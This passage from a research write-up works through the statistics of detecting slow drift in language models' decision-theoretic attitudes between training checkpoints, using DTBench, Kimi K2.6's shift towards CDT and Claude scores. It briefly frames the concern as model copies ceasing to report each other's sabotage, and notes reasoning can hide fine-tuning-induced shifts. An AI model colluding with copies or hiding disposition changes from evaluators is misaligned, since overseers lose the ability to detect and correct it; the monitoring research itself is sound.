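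The bound isn't strict, because longer training could partly make up for a weaker push towards CDT. The researchers expect the push to be weaker and noisier in realistic tasks involving several agents, but they say companies may do far more of that training than the experiment did. They also think a developer might easily cancel the effect by training for the disposition it wants. They propose testing this by having one team build a more realistic way of inducing CDT sympathies while another tries to prevent it. The evidence so far is one finished run and an earlier trial with changing settings that gave broadly similar results, which is too little to estimate how much the shift would vary between runs.

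### Released models have moved the other way

Newer models favour CDT less than older ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if competitive training against copies were common and pushed models towards CDT. Anthropic ran DTBench on its recent models for the June 2026 system card and found that the models with the best grasp of decision theory tended to agree most with EDT, as Oesterheld and colleagues had found in 2024 for earlier models.

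The correlation between capability and preference against CDT is strongest among Anthropic's models. When capability is measured by DTBench's capability questions, the correlation is 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. With TextArena, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers, it is 0.95 for Anthropic and 0.44 for OpenAI. The correlation between release date and preference against CDT is 0.97 for Anthropic's flagship models and 0.45 for OpenAI's. Across all developers, the correlation with DTBench capability is 0.80, or 0.78 when Anthropic's models are excluded.

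The correlation doesn't measure how far attitudes moved between models, since it would be 0.97 whether each new model moved 1 point or 10, so long as the moves were regular. Cooper, the specialist who checked DTBench's capability questions, gives a better idea of the level of the scores. He reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, departed from EDT's answer at least some of the time on 33 attitude items. If that count covers the whole set, the model always chose EDT's option on the other 97, and its attitude score is at least 75. Before its training, Kimi chose an option that only EDT recommends on about 69 items, or 53%.

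Anthropic has suggested that its models may be moving towards FDT, which happens to agree with EDT on most items. In Cooper's breakdown, 16 of the 33 items mix decision theory with other questions, such as whether an argument is sound. Cooper believes that EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of the remaining 17, so a preference for FDT can't explain why Opus 4.7 departed from EDT on those items. FDT could account for at most four of the exceptions. Cooper revised these figures after finding that the first version used only one run.

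Anthropic's published results are hard to use as a baseline for later tests. The card plots the scores on charts, but its text gives neither the number of samples per question nor a margin of error, though the captions of neighbouring charts on coding honesty mention 95% confidence intervals. The 102 transcripts in which Claude Mythos 5 worked through FDT's answer are consistent with a single pass over the 130 items, but Anthropic doesn't say so. The contents list of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published six weeks later, includes no decision theory evaluation.

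Epoch AI's data export is a more regular source of attitude scores. The scores come from runs at each model's maximum effort and token limit, with the developer's default sampling settings. But maximum effort may mean much more computation for one model than for another. Agreement with EDT rises with effort, so some of the apparent trend could come from longer reasoning at test time.

### Rival explanations of the trend

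More capable models may understand the problems better and therefore find EDT's or FDT's answers more convincing. Anthropic's finding about effort fits this explanation, because a model that thinks longer understands more and also agrees more with EDT, with no change in its weights. The DTBench paper tested a version of this explanation in which all models lean equally towards EDT and the more capable ones work out its answer more reliably. It predicted a model's attitude on each scenario from its score on the capability questions about that scenario, then checked whether adding the model's overall capability score improved the predictions. The overall score did improve them, so a better understanding of the particular scenario is not the full explanation. Better understanding alone also doesn't explain the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, since both companies' models have improved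 greatly.

Training text could account for that gap. LessWrong's users developed and popularised FDT and its relatives, and a model trained on more of the forum's writing, or on text influenced by it, would probably lean the same way. The strong preference for FDT among Kimi, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with this explanation, because academic philosophers more often defend CDT. These models may also favour FDT partly because they have learned to expect sympathy for it from people who ask about it, who usually are sympathetic.

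Other companies may train on text that Claude wrote, which would pass Anthropic's leanings on to their models. This would fit the small drop in the overall correlation when Anthropic's models are left out. But the student models that Liu and colleagues trained on ordinary task answers picked up at most 13% of the gap between their teachers, so imitation could explain much of the trend only if it were extensive or included explicit discussion of decision theory.

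The remaining possibility is unintended drift. It seems unlikely that every company deliberately trained its models towards EDT, so the disposition probably shifted in released models as a by-product of training for something else. Much of the known multi-agent training is cooperative, which could push models away from CDT for the same reason that Kimi's competitive training pushed it towards CDT. One of DTBench's developers takes the trend as a sign that companies aren't yet doing much training that would favour CDT.

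Comparing releases can't show what caused a shift in attitude, because successive models may differ in pretraining text, size and later training, any of which could have moved the score. Checkpoints from a single training run would separate the explanations better. If pretraining text is responsible, most of the leaning should be present by the end of pretraining, before any task training. If better understanding is responsible, the attitude score should rise along with the capability score. If cooperative training is responsible, the attitude score should rise mainly during that stage.

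The table sets the size of each measured shift beside whatever changed between the two measurements.

| What was compared | Observed shift | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 130 attitude items, one answer each | 24 items to CDT, 2 to EDT; about 17 points towards CDT | 70 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 twin dilemmas |
| Kimi K2.6, LessWrong survey item, about 1,000 answers each time | CDT answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4% | The same 70 steps |
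| Kimi K2.6, favourite decision theory, 1,000 samples | CDT named 3.4 times as often | The same 70 steps |
| Kimi K2.6, "Is it irrational to cooperate?", 20 answers each time | "Yes" rose from 0 to 18 | The same 70 steps |
| Anthropic's released models | Away from CDT as capability rises (correlation 0.97) | Everything that differs between releases |
| OpenAI's released models | Away from CDT, less regularly (correlation 0.55) | Everything that differs between releases |
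| Recent Claude models at higher effort | Towards EDT | No training, only more computation per answer |

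## What a comparison of two checkpoints can detect, and what it costs

Comparing checkpoints helps only if the test can detect the small shifts that slow erosion produces. An evaluator can calculate the smallest detectable shift before collecting any answers.

### Variation between questions and answer noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that someone could have written. Write x for a model's answer rate on an item and σ² for the variance of a single answer to it. If the model answers n items K times each, the variance of its average score is

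(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x) is how widely the answer rates vary between questions, and E[σ²] is the answer noise averaged over the questions. Asking each question more often shrinks the second term but not the first.

In the running example, E[σ²] is 1/6, and Var(x) is 1/12 because the answer rates are evenly spread. With 130 items and ten answers to each, a checkpoint's score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2.8 points. Answer noise alone would give a standard error of 1.1 points.

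The right figure depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that only answer noise matters to someone who cares about one specific set of questions. A developer who wants to know whether the model's answers to DTBench have changed can therefore ignore the variation between questions. To draw conclusions about Newcomb-like problems in general, the developer has to account for that variation and consider how well the chosen questions represent such problems.

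Treating the 1,300 answers as independent observations gives a standard error of 1.4 points, half the correct figure for the general claim. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that avoids this mistake by resampling whole questions together with all their answers.

### The formulas for two checkpoints

Miller gives one formula for the number of questions a comparison needs, and rearranges it to find the minimum detectable effect:

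n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σA²/KA + σB²/KB) / δ²

δ = (z(α/2) + z(β)) × √((ω² + σA²/KA + σB²/KB) / n)

- n is the number of items that both checkpoints answer.
- δ is the minimum detectable effect, as a fraction (0.05 is 5 points).
- α is the false-alarm rate, here 5%, and β is the chance of missing a real shift of size δ, here 20%.
- z(α/2) and z(β) are the matching cut-offs on the normal curve, 1.96 and 0.84.
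- σA² and σB² are the average answer noise of checkpoints A and B, and KA and KB are the numbers of answers per item.
- ω² is the variance, from item to item, of the true shift between the checkpoints. It equals Var(xA) + Var(xB) − 2Cov(xA, xB).

The square root in the second formula is the standard error of the difference, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true shift of exactly that size would raise an alarm only half the time, because the observed difference would fall below the threshold as often as above it. For 80% power, the true shift must be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

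Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same multiple and gives conversion factors for evaluators who consider a missed change worse than a false alarm. The factors are 1.16 for 90% power and 1.29 for 95%, which raise the 4.5 points of the running example to 5.2 and 5.8.

### Why both checkpoints should answer the same questions

Suppose checkpoint A answers one set of 130 items and checkpoint B a different set. If B's set happens to contain more puzzles on which the model favours EDT, B will score higher even though the model's dispositions haven't changed. When both answer the same items, the evaluator can subtract one checkpoint's result from the other's on each item, and the differences between items mostly cancel.

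The covariance term in ω² measures how much of the variation between items cancels when both checkpoints answer the same items. With separate item sets, the covariance is zero and ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. If the two checkpoints' answer rates correlate at 0.95 across shared items, ω² falls to 1/120. With 130 items and ten answers per item from each checkpoint, this reduces the minimum detectable effect from 11.0 points to 5.0 without requiring more answers.

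Wang reports a similar gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models that solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test, but by only 2 to 4 points after pairing the questions and averaging several answers. (These are thresholds for significance, which are lower than minimum detectable effects.)

When each model answers each item once, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the items on which the two models disagree. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) shows that the test has more power when the models agree on more items. This helps explain why a single pass over DTBench was enough to detect the change in Kimi K2.6. The comparison had a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it could detect a shift of roughly 10 points, and the observed shift was 17.

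The testing conditions should match too. Kaplan ran an unmodified model on several server instances and saw its score vary by up to about 3 points. An evaluator who tests the baseline in January and a later checkpoint in June, on different machines, may add an error that the formulas above don't include. Running both checkpoints side by side avoids this error.

### An error in Miller's example

Miller illustrates the gain from pairing with two models whose item scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's scores have variance 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the paired difference is ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. This is half the unpaired variance of 1/6. Miller gives ω² as 1/9 and reports a reduction of a third.

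The error also affects the sample size. To detect a difference of 3 points with no answer noise, the formula gives 7.85 × (1/12) / 0.03² ≈ 727 questions, not the 969 that Miller reports. A second example, with 198 questions, also uses 1/9. Miller reports that the minimum detectable effect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten, but the stated inputs give 12.9 and 6.8. The formulas are right, and the error makes the estimates too cautious, but it weakens Miller's suggestion, based on the 969, that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions.

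### What 130 items can detect

The table gives the minimum detectable effect, in points, for the 130 attitude items under the running example's assumptions about answer rates.

| What the evaluator assumes | 1 answer per item | 10 answers | 100 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate item sets | 17.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Same items, correlation 0.5 | 15.9 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
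| Same items, correlation 0.95 | 14.4 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claim about these 130 items only | 14.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0 |

For neighbouring checkpoints, a correlation of 0.95 is more plausible than 0.5, which might suit two unrelated models. Wang's measurements support the higher value. Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. The standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from answer noise, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.94 under the running example's assumptions.

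A uniform drift would give an even higher correlation. If the log-odds of every item fell by 0.6, which lowers the score by about 10 points, the answer rates before and after would correlate at 0.99. The correlation drops when training pushes some items towards EDT and others towards CDT.

The assumption of evenly spread rates changes the results only modestly. Wang found that question-level accuracies on many benchmarks follow a curve with more questions near 0 and 1 than an even spread. At a score of 50, using that curve instead lowers the average answer noise from 1/6 to 1/8 and the running example's minimum detectable effect from 4.5 points to 3.9. Wang's data come only from tests with correct answers, so attitude items may behave differently.

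Kaplan tested whether a model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't need, using 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases. The smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for a model that gave the approved answer about 95% of the time. It was 6.5 to 11 points for models that did so 85% or 63% of the time, because their answers varied more. An attitude score near 50 is in the noisier part of the scale.

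Kaplan also tested the noise estimate by sampling each model twice and comparing the samples. Two of 40 such comparisons on self-interest gave a 95% interval that excluded zero, as expected from chance. The evaluator in the running example would need one extra round of 1,300 answers for the same check. The difference between two rounds on one checkpoint should have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and a much larger gap would mean that something besides sampling, such as the server, was adding noise.

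### Why extra answers help more when checkpoints are close

Extra answers reduce only the answer noise, so they help less when that noise is a small part of the total error. In the running example, the two checkpoints' combined answer noise is 1/(3K). At a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12, which equals the answer noise at four answers per item. At a correlation of 0.95, ω² is 1/120, and the two are equal at 40 answers. Answers beyond the first few therefore add little when comparing unrelated models, but can keep improving a comparison of neighbouring checkpoints for much longer.

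Wang demonstrated the gain on the two SWE-bench runs. With one answer per question, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which isn't significant at the 5% level. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This method needs care when measuring erosion, because it also blurs any change between checkpoints. Sampling more answers from the same checkpoint avoids this.

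KA and KB can differ. The running example uses the baseline in all 20 comparisons, so extra baseline answers improve every one of them. Collecting 45 answers per item from the baseline, and still ten from each later checkpoint, raises the total by 17%, from 27,300 answers to 31,850, and lowers the minimum detectable effect for these 130 items from 4.5 points to 3.5. But any error in the baseline score also affects all 20 comparisons.

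Miller advises against reducing answer noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature zero a model always gives its most probable answer, so a 51% probability becomes 100%. In the even-spread example, this removes the answer noise but triples Var(x), from 1/12 to 1/4. It would also hide erosion, because a model whose probability of giving EDT's answer to an item fell from 90% to 60% would still give that answer every time.

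### What the answers cost

The cost is the number of answers times the tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer times the price per token. DTBench's published runs use the maximum reasoning effort, so each answer can be long. Kaplan allowed up to 8,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, which is a reasonable high estimate of the length of an answer.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These are 2025 figures for an older model, so the totals below are illustrations, and they scale in proportion to the prices. If stating an item takes 300 tokens, the input for the whole running example costs about $25.

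| Output tokens per answer | Output tokens for 27,300 answers | Output cost at $12 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (a bare choice) | 136,500 | $1.64 |
| 1,000 | 27.3 million | $328 |
| 8,000 | 218.4 million | $2,621 |

At a correlation of 0.95, three answers per item from the baseline and three from the last checkpoint would be enough to detect the whole 10-point drift. Those 780 answers, at 8,000 tokens each, cost about $76. The 19 checkpoints in between help to show when the drift happened.

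Detecting the half-point shift between two neighbouring checkpoints would take about 805 answers per item from each checkpoint, or 209,300 in all, at a cost of roughly $20,000. Even then, the result would hold only for these 130 items. For a claim about Newcomb-like problems in general, the table's floor of 2.2 points applies however much the evaluator spends.

### Reading probabilities instead of sampling answers

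A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. If it answers a multiple-choice item with a single letter, the evaluator can read the probability of EDT's letter directly, and that probability is the answer rate. Miller recommends this method where it's possible because it eliminates answer noise. The last column of the table above applies to this method. Reading all 130 items at all 21 checkpoints would cost about $2.50 at the prices used above.

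The probabilities fluctuate slightly. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks and found that the log-probabilities of its possible replies varied around stable averages. Other users' requests in the same batch can affect the calculation, and successive requests may run on different hardware. Averaging a few readings removes most of this variation.

Chauvin and colleagues used these readings to detect a single step of fine-tuning. They compared the average log-probabilities of one output token, with ten requests to each of two models. Hourly monitoring with this test would cost $0.14 a year, against $332 for a version that repeatedly asked 100 algebra questions. But the test detects any change in the weights, and a developer already knows that two checkpoints have different weights. To measure erosion, the developer has to read the probabilities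 on the attitude items themselves.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways that reading a model's answer from its first token can fail. The model may begin with "I believe the answer is", so the first token isn't an option letter, or with "A possible answer could be C", so the first token looks like the choice of option A.

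Outsiders also often lack access to log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. Researchers testing models for *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, couldn't get them from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. A developer can get them from its own checkpoints.

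Reasoning models raise a deeper problem, which access to the weights doesn't solve. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as a sum over every line of reasoning z that the model might produce:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

An evaluator who lets the model reason once and then reads the probability of its answer gets p(y | x, z), where z is that one line of reasoning. Computing p(y | x) exactly would require summing over every possible line of reasoning, and there are far too many. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that studying a single sample of a model's reasoning is inadequate for this reason.

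The reduction in variance then depends on how close the answer's probability is to 0 or 1 when the reasoning ends. For an item with an answer rate of 50%, if half of the lines of reasoning end with a 100% probability of EDT's option and half with a 100% probability of CDT's, the variance of the readings is 0.25, the same as for sampled answers. If the probabilities of EDT's option are 90% and 10% instead, the variance is 0.16. This is a modest gain, and the evaluator still has to generate all the reasoning.

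One workaround is to skip the reasoning. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) gave reasoning models an empty reasoning block and read the next-token probabilities. This measures the model's immediate answer, which may differ from the one it would give after reasoning.

In Kaplan's experiment, a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift that fine-tuning caused in a model's answers. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions with a varying share of subtly harmful answers, then asked it the self-interest questions. With 75% harmful answers and reasoning on, the model gave the approved answer 1.2 points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, which is well within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points.

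Testing a model's decision-theoretic attitudes without letting it reason first could give early warning, with little compute, of changes that reasoning hides. It could also miss cases where training changes how the model argues about a puzzle but not its first reaction. Kaplan tests models both with and without reasoning, and an evaluator tracking attitude scores would have good reason to do the same.

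### "No significant change" and "no change"

Suppose the baseline scores 50.0 and a later checkpoint scores 48.8, each with ten answers per item. For these 130 items, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval for the shift runs from −4.3 to +1.9. The interval includes zero, so the evaluator reports no significant change. But the data are compatible with a fall of 4 points, which is eight of the running example's half-point steps, as well as with no change.

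To support the stronger claim, the evaluator has to choose a margin, the largest shift that would be too small to matter, and test whether the true shift lies inside it. This equivalence test usually consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a fall larger than the margin and one to rule out a rise larger than the margin. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% on each side, matching the level of each test.

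In this example the 90% interval runs from −3.8 to +1.4 points. The evaluator can conclude that the disposition has not moved by a meaningful amount if the margin is 5 points, but not if it is 3. Kaplan reports the smallest margin that would have passed, here 3.8 points, so readers can decide whether it is small enough for their purposes.

Now suppose the same scores came from 100 answers per item. The standard error falls to 0.5 points, and the 90% interval runs from −2.0 to −0.4. The shift is now statistically significant, but the whole interval lies within a 3-point margin, so the disposition has moved by less than the evaluator decided would matter.

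Evaluators should set the margin before they see the interval, because afterward they can always pick a margin that passes. Kaplan uses 5 points as a reference and acknowledges not having fixed it before the measurements. If there is truly no shift, an equivalence test has 80% power only when the margin is at least 2.9 standard errors, or 4.7 points with ten answers per item. Slow erosion can go undetected if each checkpoint is compared only with the previous one, because each small shift can pass while the total grows. Comparing every checkpoint with the original baseline avoids this.

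An equivalence result also holds only for the settings tested. Kaplan's model with 75% harmful training data would have passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin when it reasoned, but failed by a lot when it didn't.

After a null result, evaluators sometimes calculate the test's power using the shift they observed. Card and colleagues advise against this because the result only restates the p-value. In any test, an observed difference exactly on the 5% threshold gives a power of about 50%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests instead using the observed gap to calculate how many shared questions a test would need to detect a gap of that size reliably. A 2-point gap, with ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.95, requires about 818 questions. DTBench has 130 attitude questions, 16% of that number.

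### Why weak tests exaggerate the shifts they find

A test with low power usually misses a small shift. When it does detect one, the estimate is nearly always too large, because only an unusually large observed difference can reach statistical significance. Card and colleagues illustrate this with two chatbots, the second of which 65% of people prefer. A survey of 25 people detects the preference only about 30% of the time. On an exact test at the 5% level, at least 18 of the 25 (72%) must prefer the second chatbot, so every survey that correctly detects the preference overstates it. With 100 people the threshold is 61%, and the overstatement is much smaller.

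The running example has a threshold of 3.1 points. The next table shows what the test would report for several true shifts, counting only answer noise on the 130 items.

| True shift (points) | Power | Average size of a significant result (points) | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 3.8 | 19% |
| 1 | 10% | 3.9 | 5% |
| 2 | 24% | 4.1 | under 1% |
| 4.5 | 80% | 5.1 | under 1% |

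For neighbouring checkpoints, where the true shift is half a point, a significant result overstates the shift more than sevenfold on average. Nearly one in five significant results would show a shift towards EDT when the model was drifting towards CDT. A developer who tried to correct that apparent shift might push the model further towards CDT.

Picking out the largest of several shifts has the same effect. Kaplan first ran a small test of seven kinds of disposition, in which approved answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points (interval 7 to 30). Because Kaplan had chosen that disposition partly for its large shift, the main experiment used newly written questions, on which approved answers fell by 12 points (interval 8 to 17).

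Similarly, an evaluator with a fixed set of attitude items can collect fresh answers from both checkpoints after an alarm and estimate the shift from those alone. The fresh answers didn't trigger the alarm, so the threshold can't have inflated the new estimate. In the running example, this takes another 2,600 answers, which cost about $250 at 8,000 tokens each and the prices above.

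## Limits of small problem sets

Sampling more answers can confirm that a model's replies to the 130 attitude items have changed, but it can't show how the model would answer other problems. It also helps little when the model almost always answers an item the same way, or when many items are variations on one puzzle.

### These 130 items, or all problems like them

In the running example, the minimum detectable effect is 4.5 points for a claim about these 130 items. For a claim about Newcomb-like problems in general, it is 5.0 points at a correlation of 0.95. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for tests with correct answers, between the questions in a benchmark and all the similar questions it could have included.

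The same data can show that a model has changed on a particular problem set without showing that it has changed on such problems in general. Suppose a model switches from always choosing EDT's option to always choosing CDT's on five of 130 items, and its behavior on the other 125 doesn't change. The attitude score falls by 3.8 points. If the only noise is in the model's answers, that is 2.4 standard errors, and the evaluator raises an alarm. For the general claim, the evaluator must also allow for the possibility that another 130 problems would have included fewer sensitive ones. This raises the standard error from 1.6 points to 2.3, and the same fall is no longer significant.

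A monitor that only has to raise an alarm needs only the claim about the fixed set. If training changes the answers to these items, it has changed the model, which is a reason to look further. An all-clear needs the general claim, with its larger margin, because the developer wants to know whether two copies of the model will still report each other's sabotage. Unchanged answers to 130 puzzles are evidence about that only if the puzzles represent such situations.

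Even that margin is probably too small, because the formula assumes randomly drawn items, and DTBench's items weren't drawn at random. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, so the margin describes, at best, the problems he might have written. The benchmark has very few puzzles like the smoking lesion, for example, because defenders of EDT dispute what the theory recommends there. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that, in general, larger question sets reduce the error in estimating performance on a benchmark's own kind of question. Larger sets don't show that the score carries over to other wordings or formats, or to real use.

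### Items near 0 or 100% hide erosion

A fall of 0.4 in log-odds takes an item from 50% to 40% but another from 98% only to 97%, because a given shift in log-odds changes probabilities near 50% the most. Answers to the 98% item also vary less, which partly offsets the smaller change, but an evaluator still needs about 13 times as many answers to detect a small log-odds shift on that item as on the 50% one.

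The table applies this to whole sets of 130 items with ten answers each. The last row is a simplified picture of Claude Opus 4.7, which departed from EDT's answer on 33 items. Those 33 are assumed to be at 50% and the other 97 at 98%.

| Baseline answer rates | Fall in score if all log-odds drop by 0.4 (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | The same effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
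| All items at 50% | 9.9 | 5.5 | 0.22 |
| Evenly spread (running example) | 6.6 | 4.5 | 0.27 |
| 97 items at 98%, 33 at 50% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.39 |

The test looks most sensitive for the model with the most lopsided answers when changes are measured in percentage points, but it is least sensitive for that model in log-odds. An evaluator who reported only percentage points would mistake the least sensitive case for the most sensitive one.

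A one-point change on an item at 98% is a small change in behaviour on that item, but the same push may have changed the answers to other problems much more, including problems that nobody has written down. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, unanimously prefer FDT. If the underlying rate of that preference fell from 99.9% to 99%, the log-odds would shift by 2.3, enough to take a 50% item down to 9%. A sample of 100 answers would still contain no exception 37% of the time.

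*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes a capability test in which a ceiling effect hid real improvement. Over the last 30% of one model's pretraining, its accuracy on 500 items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated around the same level, while a score that accounted for each item's difficulty kept rising.

### Counting the items that switch

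When each checkpoint answers each item once and training has changed nothing, an item that switches is equally likely to switch towards CDT or EDT. If six items switch, the probability that all six switch towards CDT is 1/64. The two-sided p-value also includes the chance that all six switch towards EDT, so it is 2/64, or 0.03. Five switches, all in the same direction, give 2/32, or 0.06, which misses the 5% threshold.

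A change confined to five items can't reach significance on this test, however consistently the model now gives its new answers. If other items switch in the opposite direction, even more changes are needed.

| Switches towards EDT | Switches towards CDT needed for significance | Net fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 28 | 10.8 |

The bottom row has 42 switches in total, about as many as chance would produce in the running example. Language researchers ran into the same limit years ago. Card and colleagues estimated that one popular 147-item test could reliably detect a difference from the best model of the time only if it was at least about 5.3 points. Papers that claimed an improvement on that test reported an average gain of 1.7 points.

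*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports a p-value of about 5 in a million for Kimi K2.6's 24 switches towards CDT and 2 towards EDT, which matches a one-sided test. The two-sided value is about 10.5 in a million. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers were testing a prediction that this training favours CDT, but a monitor for erosion in either direction needs a two-sided test. The choice doesn't change the conclusion for Kimi, but with only five switches, all in the same direction, it would determine whether the result is significant at the 5% level.

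Three abstract questions switched towards CDT and two towards EDT, so the abstract questions show no clear shift. All 21 switches on concrete scenarios went towards CDT. The 1,000 answers in which Kimi named its favourite theory are better evidence that its abstract opinions changed.

### Why rewordings add so little

The switch test assumes that items are independent. Kimi's 24 switches towards CDT fell into five types of problem, and in each type more items moved towards CDT than away from it. If items of the same type always moved together, the evidence would amount to five switches, all towards CDT, with a p-value of 0.06. That is surely too conservative, since the stories within a type differ, but the strength of the result depends on how independent the items are.

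Suppose an evaluator has a language model write 25 versions of each attitude item, as Liu and colleagues did with survey questions, and gets 3,250 questions. Let m be the number of versions per item and ρ the correlation between the results on two versions of the same item. The questions are then worth

130m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.8, this is 3,250/20.2, or about 161. The evaluator has written 25 times as many questions and gained 24% more information about problems in general. Unlimited rewordings would bring the total to only 162.5. When comparing checkpoints, ρ is the correlation between the *shifts* on two versions, and two versions with quite different answer rates may still shift together.

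Evaluators can measure ρ, and it varies a good deal. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to calculate standard errors that allow for related questions. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled its standard error, so the test is roughly as precise as 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%. Miller's third test, 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, is closest to a set of rewordings. Its standard error rose by 88%, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The ρ for attitude items might be higher or lower, and 0.8 is only an assumption.

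### Changes in wording that change the answer

Rewordings can also reveal when a model's answer depends heavily on the question's phrasing, as Kimi's did. In an informal test, Claude Fable two-boxed under the default prompt but one-boxed when told to ignore what most philosophers think and consider its own position. An evaluator who used only one of those prompts would report a firm disposition, and an evaluator who changed prompts between checkpoints would report a dramatic reversal.

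Formatting can also affect scores. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the options had uppercase instead of lowercase labels, and fell by 6 points when double brackets replaced single ones. If attitude items are as sensitive, a formatting change could shift results by more than the 4.5 points that the running example can detect.

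*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) offers a way to account for prompt wording when planning an evaluation. It treats both questions and wordings as random draws and includes a term for how a particular wording affects a particular model. Using the same wording for both checkpoints cancels most of its effect on the difference in scores. Any effect that differs between the checkpoints remains, and adding items doesn't reduce it. If, for example, the measured shift varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, the minimum detectable effect with one wording is at least 8.4 points for a claim that isn't limited to that wording. With nine wordings, the lower bound is 2.8 points.

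### Items that don't separate the theories

Answers to some attitude items depend on things other than decision theory. Emery Cooper calls these items "confounded", and they make up 16 of the 33 on which Opus 4.7 departed from EDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a user's program will train an agent to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as CDT's answer, but a model could easily say no because it thinks the matter isn't worth a warning.

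Confounded items can understate a real shift or trigger a false alarm. If 16 items don't react to the model's disposition, a 10-point shift on the other 114 appears as 8.8 points on the whole set. If training instead makes the model less inclined to volunteer warnings, and this moves those 16 items by 50 points, the attitude score moves by 6.2 points and triggers an alarm although the model's view of Newcomb's problem hasn't changed. Dropping the 16 items seems worthwhile because it would raise the minimum detectable effect only from 4.5 points to 4.8. There may be more confounded items, since Cooper's count covers only those on which Opus 4.7 departed from EDT.

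Other items are clear, but EDT and FDT recommend the same answer to them, so the score would barely change if a model shifted between the two theories. The benchmark's developers tentatively plan to add problems in which it matters whether an agent is "updateless", meaning that it sticks to the policy that looked best before it saw the evidence, as an FDT agent does in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

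### What new scenarios add

Adding new scenarios directly reduces the minimum detectable effect for a claim about problems in general. Quadrupling the set to 520 scenarios, with ten answers each, would halve it from 5.0 points to 2.5. Putting 1,300 different scenarios to each checkpoint once, instead of 130 scenarios ten times, would also reduce it, from 5.0 points to 4.5 at a correlation of 0.95 and from 8.4 to 5.0 at a correlation of 0.5. The number of answers is the same, so the extra work is in writing the scenarios and having a second expert check them. To detect the half-point shift between neighbouring checkpoints, the evaluator would need about 13,000 scenarios with ten answers each.

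It helps to find out where the noise comes from before commissioning more questions. *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work by the US standards institute NIST, compares two reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, models answered each question consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On a task about logical fallacies, they varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question. Adding questions would therefore help most on the table task, while collecting more answers per question would help most on the fallacy task.

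### Items near indifference

For the lopsided model in the table above, the evaluator could collect all 1,300 answers on the 33 wavering items. This would lower the smallest detectable log-odds shift from 0.39 to 0.22, which would take about three times as many answers if they were spread across all 130 items. However, the general claim would then rest on 33 items instead of 130.

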